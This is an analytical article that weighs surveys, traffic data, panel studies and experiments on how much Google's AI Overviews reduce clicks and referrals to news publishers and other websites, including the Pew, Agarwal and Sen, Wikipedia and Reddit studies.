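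The association's chief executive, Jason Kint, made the result sound worse than it was. In *Facts*, Kint (2025) wrote that referrals were down 10% "over just eight weeks", which a reader could take to mean that traffic had fallen by a tenth in two months. The survey compared those weeks with the year before. Kint also told Digiday that AI Overviews had directly caused the losses. Many members believed this, but a year-on-year comparison can't establish it.

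Similarweb, another firm that estimates traffic from outside, produced two figures that publishers quoted widely that summer. Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) reported that worldwide search traffic had fallen 15% in a year, and that the share of news searches ending without a click had risen from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched. The share that did produce a click therefore fell from 44% to about 31%, so news sites as a group would have kept their visits only if people had made about 40% more news searches. Columbia Journalism Review called AI search "the culprit", but neither figure separates searches that had a summary from those that did not.

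### Are the examples selective?

Google's charge that its critics pick isolated cases fits some of this evidence well. Digital Content Next lobbies for publishers, and its members chose whether to take part. It also anonymised the companies (Tobitt, 2025, *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic*), so outsiders can't check their figures. A July 2026 study by the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, covered only eight publishers, and its headline finding is a forecast for 2027 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). The Journal's chart covered ten well-known publishers, but it included two clear winners, which suggests that the newspaper wasn't looking only for losers.

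It is very hard to argue that selective examples produced the decline in Chartbeat's data. Chartbeat's clients are not a random sample of the web, or even of news sites, but they signed up to use an analytics tool, not to campaign against Google. The losses appear among small, medium-sized and large sites and in nearly every region, though whether the typical loss is 30% or 40% is open to dispute. Google's claim that total clicks are stable doesn't contradict the decline, since publishers receive only part of those clicks.

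### Did the declines begin before AI summaries?

Some publishers' search traffic began falling before AI Overviews launched. Business Insider's fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and about two of those three years came before the launch. UCLA Anderson Review listed that decline among the effects of searches that end without a click. The website Nick Fox mentioned without naming, which blamed AI for an earlier drop, was presumably a similar case.

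Chartbeat's wider data show a different pattern. Tobitt's 2026 article reports that Google search referrals have fallen 21% since May 2023 and by a third in the latest year alone. If both figures describe the same group of sites, referrals in November 2024 must have been about 18% higher than in May 2023. The American presidential election surely accounts for some of that rise. But if referrals had already been falling substantially before AI Overviews, they should have been lower in November 2024 than in May 2023, even with the election.

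A longer series shows a similar pattern. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*, search supplied 15.5% of traffic to 565 British and American news sites in January 2019, 20.6% at the start of the pandemic in March 2020 and 19% in July 2025. However, these figures include Discover. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* pointed out that Discover had become the main source of Google referrals by then, so its growth could have hidden a long decline in ordinary search.

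Google's objection about timing is right for certain companies and mostly wrong for publishers as a group. But publishers who blame the summaries also have to explain why the drop took so long. Search's share of North American page views was still 21% in the third quarter of 2025, more than a year after AI Overviews arrived. It then fell to 16% in the fourth quarter and 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

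The timing has reasonable explanations. Google launched AI Mode in the United States only in May 2025. It also began showing overviews for more searches. Shah said in August 2026 that about half of the queries relevant to Ziff Davis triggered one, up from about 36% a quarter earlier. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, which published the Chartbeat data that Tobitt used, observed that Google had largely kept overviews away from hard news. But Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge* reproduced a passage in which Newman cautioned that the overviews' share of the blame was uncertain. His caution is sound, because any other change to search in late 2025 would fit the dates equally well.

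### Could something else explain the losses?

The news cycle inflates the decline in any comparison that starts in late 2024. For example, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that total American visits to top news sites fell 30% from a peak in November 2024, the month of the election, to August 2026. The news cycle can explain little of the 40% fall, however, because July 2025 was not an election month in the United States and July 2026 had the last weeks of a World Cup.

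Changing reader habits are harder to dismiss as a cause of lost traffic. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argued in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that AI is not the root cause, because the number of people who go straight to a publisher or search for it by name had been falling for some time. The research firm SparkToro found that visits to the top million sites also fell, by 12.2% between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, while the number of web users grew by 24% (Rijo, 2026, *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*). Apps and an unusually high starting point after the pandemic may have contributed to that drop, alongside AI.

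In Chartbeat's network, search traffic fell while other channels held steady through 2025. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported that direct traffic had grown in the playbook figures a year later. A general loss of interest in publishers should have reduced traffic from every channel, so it is a poor explanation for the decline at these sites, though other sites may differ.

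Publishers' traffic records can't show whether people have changed how they search. Chartbeat's code runs only when somebody opens a page, so it doesn't record people who never arrive. A publisher loses one visit from Google whether a person reads an AI Overview and stops there, asks ChatGPT instead, or looks for a video on YouTube. The records don't distinguish between these cases, but only in the first did Google's summary displace a click. Chatbots send publishers less than 1% of their page views, so readers who switched to chatbots are not returning through them.

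Most major British news publishers became less visible in Google's results during 2026, according to findings from the search-data firm Sistrix reported in *Most major U.K. news publishers saw Google search visibility fall in 2026* (Owen, 2026). Visibility here is a score for how prominently a site ranks. A site that slips from second place to eighth loses clicks whether or not a summary appears at the top of the page, so lower rankings probably explain part of the British publishers' lost search traffic, but total referrals don't show how much.

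To separate the effect of AI summaries from that of lower rankings, a publisher has to look at pages whose ranking held. In 2025 the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, told the competition regulator that a car publisher's traffic to articles that ranked first had fallen by 25% even though its visibility in search had risen by 7%. Digiday reported the example in its article on the Digital Content Next survey. Lower rankings can't explain the drop, but fewer searches for those cars could, and the association naturally chose a case that helped its argument.

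## What observed searches show about clicking

Counting the people who read a summary and never reach a publisher's page requires observing the search itself. Researchers have followed a panel of Google users from page to page, and marketing firms have compared click-through rates on results pages with and without a summary. Their estimates range from roughly 40% to almost 90% fewer clicks when a summary appears. The estimates differ largely because they cover different searches and sites.

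### Pew's panel

The best-known study is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew, a non-partisan American research organisation, obtained a list of every web page that 900 American adults visited on a tracked device in March 2025. The list contained 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

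Pew counted a click towards the summary if the link appeared in both places, so the 1% can be added to the 8%. About 9% of visits to pages with a summary therefore led to a click of either kind. The overall gap is six points, or 40%, compared with seven points, or 47%, for ordinary results alone.

Google said that Pew's method was flawed and that the study used a "skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic, according to Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*. Google did not say what the flaws were, a complaint made in Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic*. Pew's Aaron Smith replied in the BBC's *You might be ghosting the internet. Can it survive?* (2025) that web analytics firms had found much the same thing.

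The charge about the queries is weak, because Pew didn't choose them. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, the panel's organisers recruited people from a list of postal addresses, and Pew weighted the data to match the adult population. Some searches are surely missing, because members only had to install the tracking app on one device. People who agree to be tracked may also differ from those who refuse. But neither problem seems likely to halve the click rate on one kind of page.

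Search Engine Journal also quoted Duane Forrester, formerly of Microsoft's search engine Bing, who thought the sample was far too small compared with the roughly 500 billion searches Google handles each month. This objection is mistaken, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of searches in the sample and hardly at all on their share of the world's searches. The article also criticised margins of error of up to 13.7 points, but these apply to age groups within the panel, not to the click gap. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed 91,121 visits from the same Pew data and allowed for each person's clicking habits. Their estimate of the gap is 13 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

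The journal's complaint about timing is much stronger. Pew knew what people had searched for in March but not what Google had shown them, so it ran the searches again in April and recorded the results. Google may have added summaries in between. DMG Media, the publisher of the Daily Mail, told the UK competition regulator in *Proposed decision on the CMA’s strategic market status investigation* that the share of its tracked American searches with a summary rose overnight in April 2025 from just over 7.5% to more than 15%.

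Some of Pew's "summary" pages therefore probably had no summary when the panel member saw them. If a third of them had none, and people clicked on those at the usual 15% rate, the rate on pages that did have a summary was 4.5%. Such errors make the published gap narrower than the true one, unless the searches that gained a summary in April got few clicks anyway.

The delay also made Pew miss some clicks. Pew counted a click on a result only if the next page a person opened matched a link on the results page it collected in April. A news story that ranked well on 3 March had probably dropped off that page by then, and Pew would have recorded a click on it as leaving Google for some other site. Both click rates are therefore probably too low, and Pew would have missed clicks on news most often. If the real rates were 30% and 16%, the proportional gap would be the same, but the difference in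 the number of clicks would be twice as large.

### Would those searches have earned clicks anyway?

Google adds summaries to some kinds of searches more often than others. In Pew's data, they appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word, but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may leave without clicking even if there is no summary.

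This selection could in principle produce Pew's whole result. Suppose summaries have no effect on clicking and there are only two kinds of search: quick look-ups, which lead to a click 5% of the time, and searches for something to read, which lead to a click 17% of the time. If look-ups make up three-quarters of searches with a summary and one-sixth of those without, the click rates would be 8% with a summary and 15% without, the same as Pew's.

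Chapekis and colleagues tested part of this explanation. Their regression compares searches with and without a summary while holding constant the number of words, whether the search is a question, whether it contains both a noun and a verb, and who is searching. The odds of a click (clicks divided by non-clicks) were still about half as high with a summary. Without a summary, the odds were only 14% lower for questions than for other searches. Selection therefore exists, but the part of it visible in the wording of searches is too small to explain the gap.

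The same regression somewhat helps Google's case, because the gap narrows as searches get longer. When the model treats length as a simple word count, a summary is associated with 46% lower odds of a click on a three-word search that isn't a question, but only 21% lower odds on a ten-word question with a noun and a verb. The 21% figure is rough because some of the coefficients behind it are imprecise. Still, Google shows summaries most often on long questions, so an average gap may overstate the loss on typical searches with a summary.

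Wording is also a poor guide to what people want. This model treats "How many grams are in an ounce" and "how do I appeal against a parking fine" as similar, though the second person may well need a whole page. Pixel Envy also pointed out that Google has long shown other boxes that answer questions directly, such as featured snippets (extracts from a single web page). Pew's figures don't separate pages with these boxes from pages without them. The boxes appear both with and without summaries, so it is unclear which way they bias the result. Chapekis and colleagues rightly make no causal claim.

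### Seer Interactive's click rates

The marketing agency Seer Interactive has tracked click-through rates over a longer period. Its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 5.47 million search queries and 2.43 billion impressions for 53 brands, including the outdoor-clothing company Salomon and the database company MongoDB. Most of the brands are not news sites, so their click-through rates are a poor guide to newspapers' rates, but the changes over time are informative.

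| Month | Click-through rate, searches with a summary | Click-through rate, searches without |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.19% | 2.75% |
| June 2025 | 2.06% | 3.07% |
| December 2025 | 1.31% | 3.16% |
| February 2026 | 2.36% | 3.82% |

Searches with a summary had the higher click rate in January 2025, probably because of how Seer sorted them. Seer labeled each query by whether its most recent results page had a summary, then applied that label to all fourteen months. The middle column therefore follows a fixed set of queries, many of which presumably had no summary at the start.

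Seer rightly lists the fixed label as a limitation, but it also makes the data more useful for judging whether summaries tend to appear on queries that already drew few clicks. The queries that ended up with summaries started with a slightly higher click rate than the others. Their rate fell 59% during 2025, while the rate for the others rose 15%.

Seer suggests that click rates rose on informational searches without a summary because summaries took over the searches that earn few clicks, leaving those from people who want to click. This is hard to reconcile with Seer's own method, which gives each query a fixed label, so a query can't move from one group to the other. The explanation could work only if people began searching more for the high-click queries within the group without summaries.

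Ahrefs later extended its before-and-after comparison. According to its press release *New Research*, it compared desktop click rates in December 2023, before AI Overviews existed, with those in December 2025 for 150,000 search terms that show a summary and 150,000 informational ones that don't. Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* puts the loss at 58% for position one and 19% for position ten. The comparison group accounts for changes that affected all informational searches, but not for anything else Google changed only on the searches that got summaries.

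The rate on searches with a summary rose from 1.31% in December to 2.36% in February, although Seer had forecast that the decline would continue into 2026. Part of this increase may be seasonal, since the rate on other searches rose by a fifth over the same two months. But the gap between the two groups also narrowed, from 59% to 38%. The February rate on searches with a summary was still a third lower than a year earlier.

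Two months is a short time, and Seer's numbers vary considerably with its sample. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reported that the rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in an earlier edition and 1.8% in the new one. According to PPC Land, the earlier edition covered only 3,119 informational queries from 42 organisations. It also showed click rates falling 41% even on searches without a summary. In the new edition, one client supplies 47% of the impressions on informational searches where a summary appears but doesn't cite the brand. Leaving that client out raises the average click rate for those searches from 0.94% to about 1.61%.

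### When the rate halves and the clicks don't

Seer published the counts behind its steepest monthly drop in click rates, which came on informational searches where the summary linked to the brand.

| Month in 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15,797,234 | 398,798 | 2.52% |
| October | 33,100,739 | 400,271 | 1.21% |
| November | 39,500,144 | 301,783 | 0.76% |

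In October the click-through rate fell by 52%, but the brands got 1,473 more clicks than in September because their links appeared twice as often. At September's rate, October's impressions would have produced about 836,000 clicks, 435,000 more than the brands got, but the brands didn't have those extra clicks in September either. Seer doesn't know whether the links appeared more often because of the brands' own work or because Google changed how it chose its sources.

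In November, by contrast, clicks to these brands fell by a quarter while impressions rose another 19%. The click-through rate dropped to 0.76%. It would have dropped to 1.01% if clicks had held steady. Without figures for November 2024, one can't tell how much of the drop was seasonal.

A click-through rate alone is weak evidence of lost traffic, because it can fall when impressions rise even if clicks stay the same. It is equally weak evidence of a recovery, since the improvement in early 2026 could reflect more clicks or fewer impressions.

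Seer also found that brands got more clicks when the summary cited them. Per million impressions on informational searches, brands got about 33,500 clicks where there was no summary, 20,700 where a summary cited them and 9,400 where a summary didn't cite them. As Seer acknowledges, strong sites are more likely both to be cited and to attract clicks, so the citation probably accounts for only part of the difference.

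### The Daily Mail's 89%

The largest figure in the dispute, an 89% drop in the click rate, comes from DMG Media's submission. In June and July 2025, when the Daily Mail ranked in the top ten on a British desktop search without a summary, people clicked its link 25.23% of the time. When there was a summary and a visible Daily Mail link, they clicked 2.79% of the time. The drop was 87% on British phones. In the United States, it was 85% on desktop and 87% on phones.

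These figures describe one publisher's click rate on searches where it already ranked well. They don't mean the Daily Mail lost 89% of its search traffic. In October 2025 its search director, Carly Steven, put the effect on the site's traffic at a "very, very low single-digit" percentage, according to Digiday's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*. Steven said summaries seldom appeared on breaking news, and by the time one did, "the story's probably moved on".

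The two numbers are reasonably consistent. DMG found summaries on nearly 14% of the British search terms it tracked. If all the terms bring in equal traffic, an 89% loss on those 14% removes about 12% of search clicks. More than 60% of the Mail's traffic comes directly to the site. If Google search supplies a quarter of the traffic, the total loss is about 3%.

Selection probably explains much of the 89%. More than 60% of the Mail's search traffic comes from people who type its name along with a topic, such as "Meghan Markle Daily Mail". They click far more often than other searchers, so if Google rarely shows them a summary, they raise the click rate for searches without one. Tobitt's *Google AI Overviews leads to dramatic reduction in clickthroughs for Mail Online* reports figures from an earlier analysis of 5,000 search terms, which Steven gave in May 2025. Even when the Mail ranked first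 and there was no summary, the desktop click rate was only about 13%. The later analysis found an average nearly twice that over the top ten positions, which makes little sense unless it included many more searches for the Mail by name.

The average loss in the May analysis was 56% on desktop and 48% on phones. In a wider study of British publishers, the search-data firm Authoritas, which also supplied the numbers for DMG's submission, found a loss of almost 50% per query (Brooker (2025), in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*). A loss of about half is therefore a better guide for publishers in general than 89%.

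Steven also described a single search, "Noor Alfallah news", about a film producer. The Mail ranked first and got about 6,000 clicks from some 18,000 American searches. After a summary appeared, clicks fell to 100. Comparing the same search before and after rules out differences between search terms, but interest in celebrity news fades quickly and Steven gave no count of searches for the later period, so fewer searches may explain some of the drop.

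In its submission, DMG also reported shorter visits and more bounces for 100 articles with AI summaries than for 100 without. This conflicts with Google's claim about click quality, though the two sets of articles may have differed in other ways.

### How often summaries appear and what they cite

A large gap in click rates matters little if summaries are rare. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the overall share of queries with a summary was low partly because sport made up half of the trending queries, and only 9.8% of sport queries had one. Summaries appeared on 46% of queries about hobbies and leisure, 40% about science and 27% about health, but only 7.5% about politics. A gardening magazine therefore faces a greater risk than a political news site, even if the gap in click rates is the same for both.

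The typical overview in the audit cited eight sources. YouTube was the most cited site, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. USA Today came fifth, with 2.8% of all citations, and was the only news publisher in the top five. Three months later, the Journal reported its owner's threat to leave Google. Leaving would have deprived Google of more source material than most publishers could withhold, at least for sport and other trending subjects.

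AI summaries spread their citations more widely than ordinary results do. The 100 most-cited sites received 57% of the links in summaries, while the 100 most common sites in ordinary results received 72%. Google could fairly call this an opportunity for smaller publishers. But Pew's panel clicked links inside summaries on only 1% of visits, so a citation brings much less traffic than a normal listing.

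Xu and colleagues relied on other researchers' experiments for the size of the traffic loss rather than measuring it themselves. They found that the advertising revenue at risk depends on the subject. Display ads appeared on 60% of the cited pages about sport but 28% of those about health, where sites more often earn money in other ways.

Other counts found AI summaries on a much larger share of searches than the audit's 13.7%. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported in July that Similarweb found them on about 43% of queries and Semrush on about 48%, up from between 13% and 20% a year earlier. The firms and the audit sampled different queries, so the exact share is uncertain, but the growth is too large for differences in method alone to explain.

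### From click rates to lost clicks

Multiplying the number of searches by the share that show a summary and by the gap in click rates gives an estimate of the clicks lost to summaries. With Pew's figures, 1,000 searches × 18% × 7 percentage points gives about 13 lost clicks. Without summaries, the same searches would have produced 150 clicks at a rate of 15%, so the loss is about 8%. Counting clicks on links inside the summaries reduces the loss to about 11 clicks, or 7%.

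This assumes that the summary causes the whole gap. The table also shows the results if selection accounts for half of the gap, and the results at the higher shares reported for July 2026. The percentages are shares of the clicks that websites would have received without summaries.

| Searches with a summary | Lost clicks per 1,000 searches if the whole gap is causal | Lost clicks per 1,000 searches if half the gap is causal |
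|---|---|---|
| 18% | 13 (8%) | 6 (4%) |
| 43% | 30 (20%) | 15 (11%) |
| 48% | 34 (22%) | 17 (13%) |

The higher rows are less certain because Google has added summaries to searches that Pew's panel saw without them, and the gap may be different for those searches. The rows still show how much searches must grow to offset the lost clicks. If summaries removed 8% of clicks, a 9% rise in ordinary searches was enough to keep total clicks level. By July 2026, with summaries on 43% of searches, it would have taken a 25% rise.

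SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026) estimates that 68% of American searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60% in 2024, so the share with a click fell by about a fifth. SparkToro attributes the change "almost certainly" to AI Overviews, but its own figures don't quite support that. It estimates that summaries appear on a little over 20% of searches and cut clicks on those by nearly 60%, which would remove roughly 12% of all clicks. SparkToro also switched to a different panel between the two years, which could account for some of the remaining drop, and its clicks include those on ads and on Google's other sites.

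Google's ads and other features may also have taken some clicks. The search consultant Solis suggested that they might matter more than summaries in some markets, and examined this using Similarweb data on searches for headphones, jeans, online games and greeting cards.

Chartbeat recorded a 40% fall in Google referrals in the year to July 2026. By the same arithmetic, referrals would have fallen by only 14% if summaries had spread from 15% to 43% of the searches that lead to news sites and each had cut clicks by 47%, as in Pew's data. To explain the full 40% at that rate, summaries would have had to reach about 95% of those searches, or 54% if each cut clicks by the Daily Mail's figure of 89%.

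## What experiments and natural experiments show

Pew's figures can't show how many clicks websites lose because of summaries, because Google chooses which searches get one. To measure a summary's effect, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who make the same kinds of search but don't see it. Some researchers did this in 2026 by hiding summaries from randomly chosen people. Others used natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as Google's country-by-country launch, separates similar groups. Their results range from 40% fewer clicks to 12% more comments on Reddit, largely because they measured different things.

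### An experiment that hid the summaries

The most direct evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 the researchers, from the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited American adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed an extension that checked their previous 20 days of browsing history, and the researchers excluded light users of Google or the web. That left 1,065 people, fewer than the roughly 1,500 in the registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026).

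The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks. A group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got AI Mode for every search. Because the extension hid the summaries inside the browser, the researchers could tell which searches in the first two groups triggered one.

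Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the results page, including links inside the summary. They counted ad clicks separately. The first two groups made 70,132 searches.

| Searches | Measure | Google as usual | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that trigger a summary | Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| | Share with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Those that don't | Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
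| | Share with no click | 50% | 47% |
| All searches | Clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| | Share with no click | 60% | 50% |

Summaries reduced clicks by 38% on the searches that trigger them, which made up about 42% of the total. A June 2026 revision put that reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, and this is the source of the widely quoted 40%. Across all searches, however, the reduction was 19%, or about 16% excluding the small difference on searches that don't trigger a summary. That difference is probably due to chance, since the extension changed nothing on those pages.

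The main result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact size of the effect is less certain. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those using Google as usual averaged 15.95 clicks on searches that trigger a summary, and those with summaries hidden averaged 7.56 more (standard error 2.03). That is a 32% loss of clicks when summaries are shown, with a 95% interval from a little under 20% to a little over 40%.

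The loss per person is smaller than the loss per search because people who saw summaries searched slightly more, about 98 times in two weeks compared with 93. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries don't meaningfully change how often people search, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. The standard error is 8.57 searches, so summaries could have increased searching by more than a fifth or reduced it by an eighth. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out Google's claim that AI features lead people to search more. People would have to search about 23% more to make up for the lost clicks, which is at the upper edge of what the data allow.

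Nearly all of the loss came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of summaries appeared. Clicks on those searches fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, and clicks on the first ordinary result roughly halved. Summaries lower down had no visible effect, but Google chose the positions, so the searches with lower summaries may have differed in other ways.

### Clicks returned, click quality and satisfaction

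The 40% figure already accounts for the clicks that summaries send to websites. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, says about 7% of clicks came from links in the summary. Radsch, a media-policy advocate and the paper's discussant, gives the revised click rates as 0.37 clicks per search with summaries and 0.62 without. On those figures, for every 1,000 searches with a summary, websites gain about 26 clicks from its links and lose about 276 on ordinary results, or roughly one gained for every ten lost. The billions of weekly clicks that Nick Fox attributes to AI features are compatible with this ratio.

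Agarwal and Sen also found in their experiment that clicks were of equal quality on average with and without summaries. If summaries reduce clicks by 40% without changing their average quality, they also reduce quality clicks by about 40% on these searches. Liz Reid's claim that Google sends slightly more quality clicks overall could still be true, but the additional clicks would have to come from other searches or from growth in the number of searches.

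Google could reply that summaries make people better off by saving them visits to websites. Agarwal and Sen asked participants about this after paying them, so that nobody had a reason to please the researchers. People in the first two groups gave Google almost identical ratings, about four out of five for overall satisfaction and the ease of finding information. The AI Mode group was clearly less satisfied, so the questions could detect a large change, but a general rating of Google could easily fail to reflect a few seconds saved on each search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, which suggests that few people miss the summaries when they are gone but is weaker evidence that summaries are of no use to them.

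The AI Mode group clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which if anything raises AI Mode's figure. But participants had to use AI Mode even just to find a particular website, which few people would choose to do. Many left this group early or installed other extensions to get ordinary results back. The researchers rightly treat the comparison as exploratory.

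### How far the result applies

Google's usual objections to outside studies mostly don't apply to this experiment. The participants typed their own searches, so the researchers did not select the queries. Both groups used Google during the same weeks, so an earlier decline in traffic can't explain the difference. Radsch adds that when the researchers later switched the groups, the effect reversed.

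The experiment's main limitation is that it covered only Americans who take part in paid research, using desktop computers for two weeks. Radsch expects a larger loss on phones, but the Daily Mail's click rates fell by about as much on phones as on desktops. The results also aren't broken down by type of website, so the loss for news publishers may differ.

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found about 40% fewer clicks on searches with a summary. The agreement makes it less likely that the result came from something peculiar to one browser extension or one group of volunteers.

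Neither experiment tests Google's claim that total clicks are stable, because an increase in searches could offset the loss. A 19% loss across all searches is also less than half the 40% decline that Chartbeat recorded at publishers in a single year. Unless summaries reduce clicks to publishers far more than to the average website, they can't be the only cause of that decline.

### Wikipedia in English, German and French

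*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), a University of Washington study, used the gradual launch of AI Overviews as a natural experiment. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until March 2025. The study compared English Wikipedia articles with German or French articles on the same subjects, using Wikipedia's monthly counts of visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. The German comparison covered about 500,000 subjects and the French one about 531,000.

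The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly search visits to the English article on volcanoes fall from 1,000 to 900, while visits to the German one fall from 100 to 95. The 5% drop for the German article suggests that visits to the English one would have fallen to 950 without AI Overviews. The estimated effect is then the drop from 950 to 900, or about 5%, rather than the full 10%.

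Search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition (95% interval about 3% to 8%) and by 4.82% relative to the French edition (about 2% to 7%). The average of the two estimates corresponds to about 100 million fewer visits a month. The researchers calculate that a drop of that size would cost a site that sells advertising between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month.

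These results assume that English visits would otherwise have changed in step with German and French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no sign of a relative decline in English before May 2024. In their sensitivity test, the German result still rules out an effect of zero if other causes moved the languages apart each month by no more than 40% of the largest monthly shift before the launch. For the French result, the limit is 35%. This margin is only moderate, because five months of earlier data are a short record of normal drift.

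The estimate depends heavily on the comparison language. Search visits to the English edition fell by 16.5% relative to the Japanese edition up to July 2024. The researchers put less weight on this figure because the Japanese edition has a different readership and the period is shorter. School holidays may also have affected the figure, since American schools close in early summer while Japanese schools stay open until late July.

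An April 2026 version of the paper reported a loss of about 15%, and other researchers still cite that number. That version counted page views from all sources and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. The estimate later fell to 5%, which must be due to the different comparison languages and period. The switch from all page views to search visits can't explain the drop, because if AI Overviews reduce only visits that begin with a search, search visits should fall by at least as large a percentage as all page views. German and French are probably the better comparison, but the size of the change is a good reason not to treat 5% as precise.

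Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure, Southern reported. Referral counts include visits from other search engines, and Wikipedia does not publish counts below ten for a single article. They also omit the further pages that a reader would have opened after arriving from Google, so they probably understate the total loss. But gaps that affect English and German equally cancel out in the comparison. They could overturn the result only if referral counts had become less complete for English alone at about the time AI Overviews launched. The researchers also tried several ways of filling in the missing small counts, and the estimates barely changed.

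### Why one study finds 40% and the other 5%

The two figures describe different groups of searches.

| Study | Clicks or visits counted | Place and period | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on searches that trigger a summary | United States, desktop, early 2026 | 38–40% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on all searches | United States, desktop, early 2026 | 19% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | All search visits to English Wikipedia | Worldwide, May to December 2024 | About 5% |

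The Wikipedia figure includes readers in countries without AI Overviews and searches that never showed one. If a summary removes 40% of clicks, a 5% loss overall means that summaries appeared on about 13% of the searches that would have led to English Wikipedia. If 40% of those searches came from the United States (an invented share), and nobody elsewhere saw a summary, summaries would have had to appear on about a third of the American searches. Pew found summaries on only 18% of American searches in March 2025, but on 60% of those that began with a question word, and many people use Wikipedia to answer questions. Google also extended AI Overviews to Britain and India in August 2024, so the 5% loss would require a lower American rate.

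The period studied explains much of the remaining difference. By early 2026, summaries appeared on 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. At that rate, a site would lose about 17% of its search visits if each summary still removed 40% of clicks. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to Wikipedia's losses in 2026, and quoting it as evidence that the effect is small would be a mistake.

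The studies are compatible, but the Wikipedia study doesn't confirm the 40% figure because nobody knows which searches for Wikipedia articles showed a summary. If summaries appeared on 26% of searches and reduced clicks on those searches by 20%, the overall loss would also be about 5%.

Wikipedia also differs from most websites in two ways that have opposite effects on its traffic. Summaries cite it unusually often, which should bring it some clicks, but a few sentences can replace many visits to an encyclopaedia. It still lost visits overall, which is evidence against the idea that clicks from citations make up for those lost to summaries. The study does not show whether other sites gained the visits Wikipedia lost.

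### A gain for Reddit

The best evidence for Google's position comes from Reddit. Ordinary search lists Reddit communities that contain adult material, but Google doesn't allow AI Overviews to cite them. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this rule to compare 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones between January 2024 and July 2025. After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

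The researchers' explanation is that a summary can replace a fact but not a discussion. Someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris may still want to hear from residents after reading the summary. Comments increased in communities devoted to facts, but the increase was 2.3 times as large in those devoted to opinions, advice and personal experience.

This supports Reid's statement that traffic is moving towards forums, and suggests that summaries cause some of the shift. But the study counted comments, not visits from Google, so it doesn't show how many clicks Reddit gained or lost. About a quarter of the estimated gain also comes from a decline in the adult communities, where average daily comments fell from 32.3 to 28.8. Anything else that reduced comments in adult communities or increased them in general ones after August 2024 would look like an effect of summaries. For example, Google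 may have started to rank general discussions higher in its ordinary results.

Reddit's gain offers little reassurance to news publishers, because Zhang and colleagues place news among the kinds of content that a summary can more easily replace. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the extra gain for communities based on experience disappeared for comments and fell by 59% for the number of people commenting. A conversational search can answer follow-up questions that would once have sent someone to the discussion. As Google merges AI Mode with AI Overviews, Reddit's advantage may shrink further.

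### Searches that moved to ChatGPT

Google is right that its summaries are not the only thing taking readers from websites. A study reported by PPC Land found that traditional searches fell 9.4% when more people got access to ChatGPT's search feature. Websites lose most of the visits when a search moves to ChatGPT. Liu cites figures from Shi, Gu and Zhu's *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) showing that a visit to another website accompanies 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

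Even if the 9.4% applied to all Google users, it would explain less than a quarter of the decline at Chartbeat's publishers. The figure also seems to conflict slightly with Google's statement that searches are growing. Both can be true if searches would have grown faster without ChatGPT, but then lost searches don't explain why total clicks from Google would fall.

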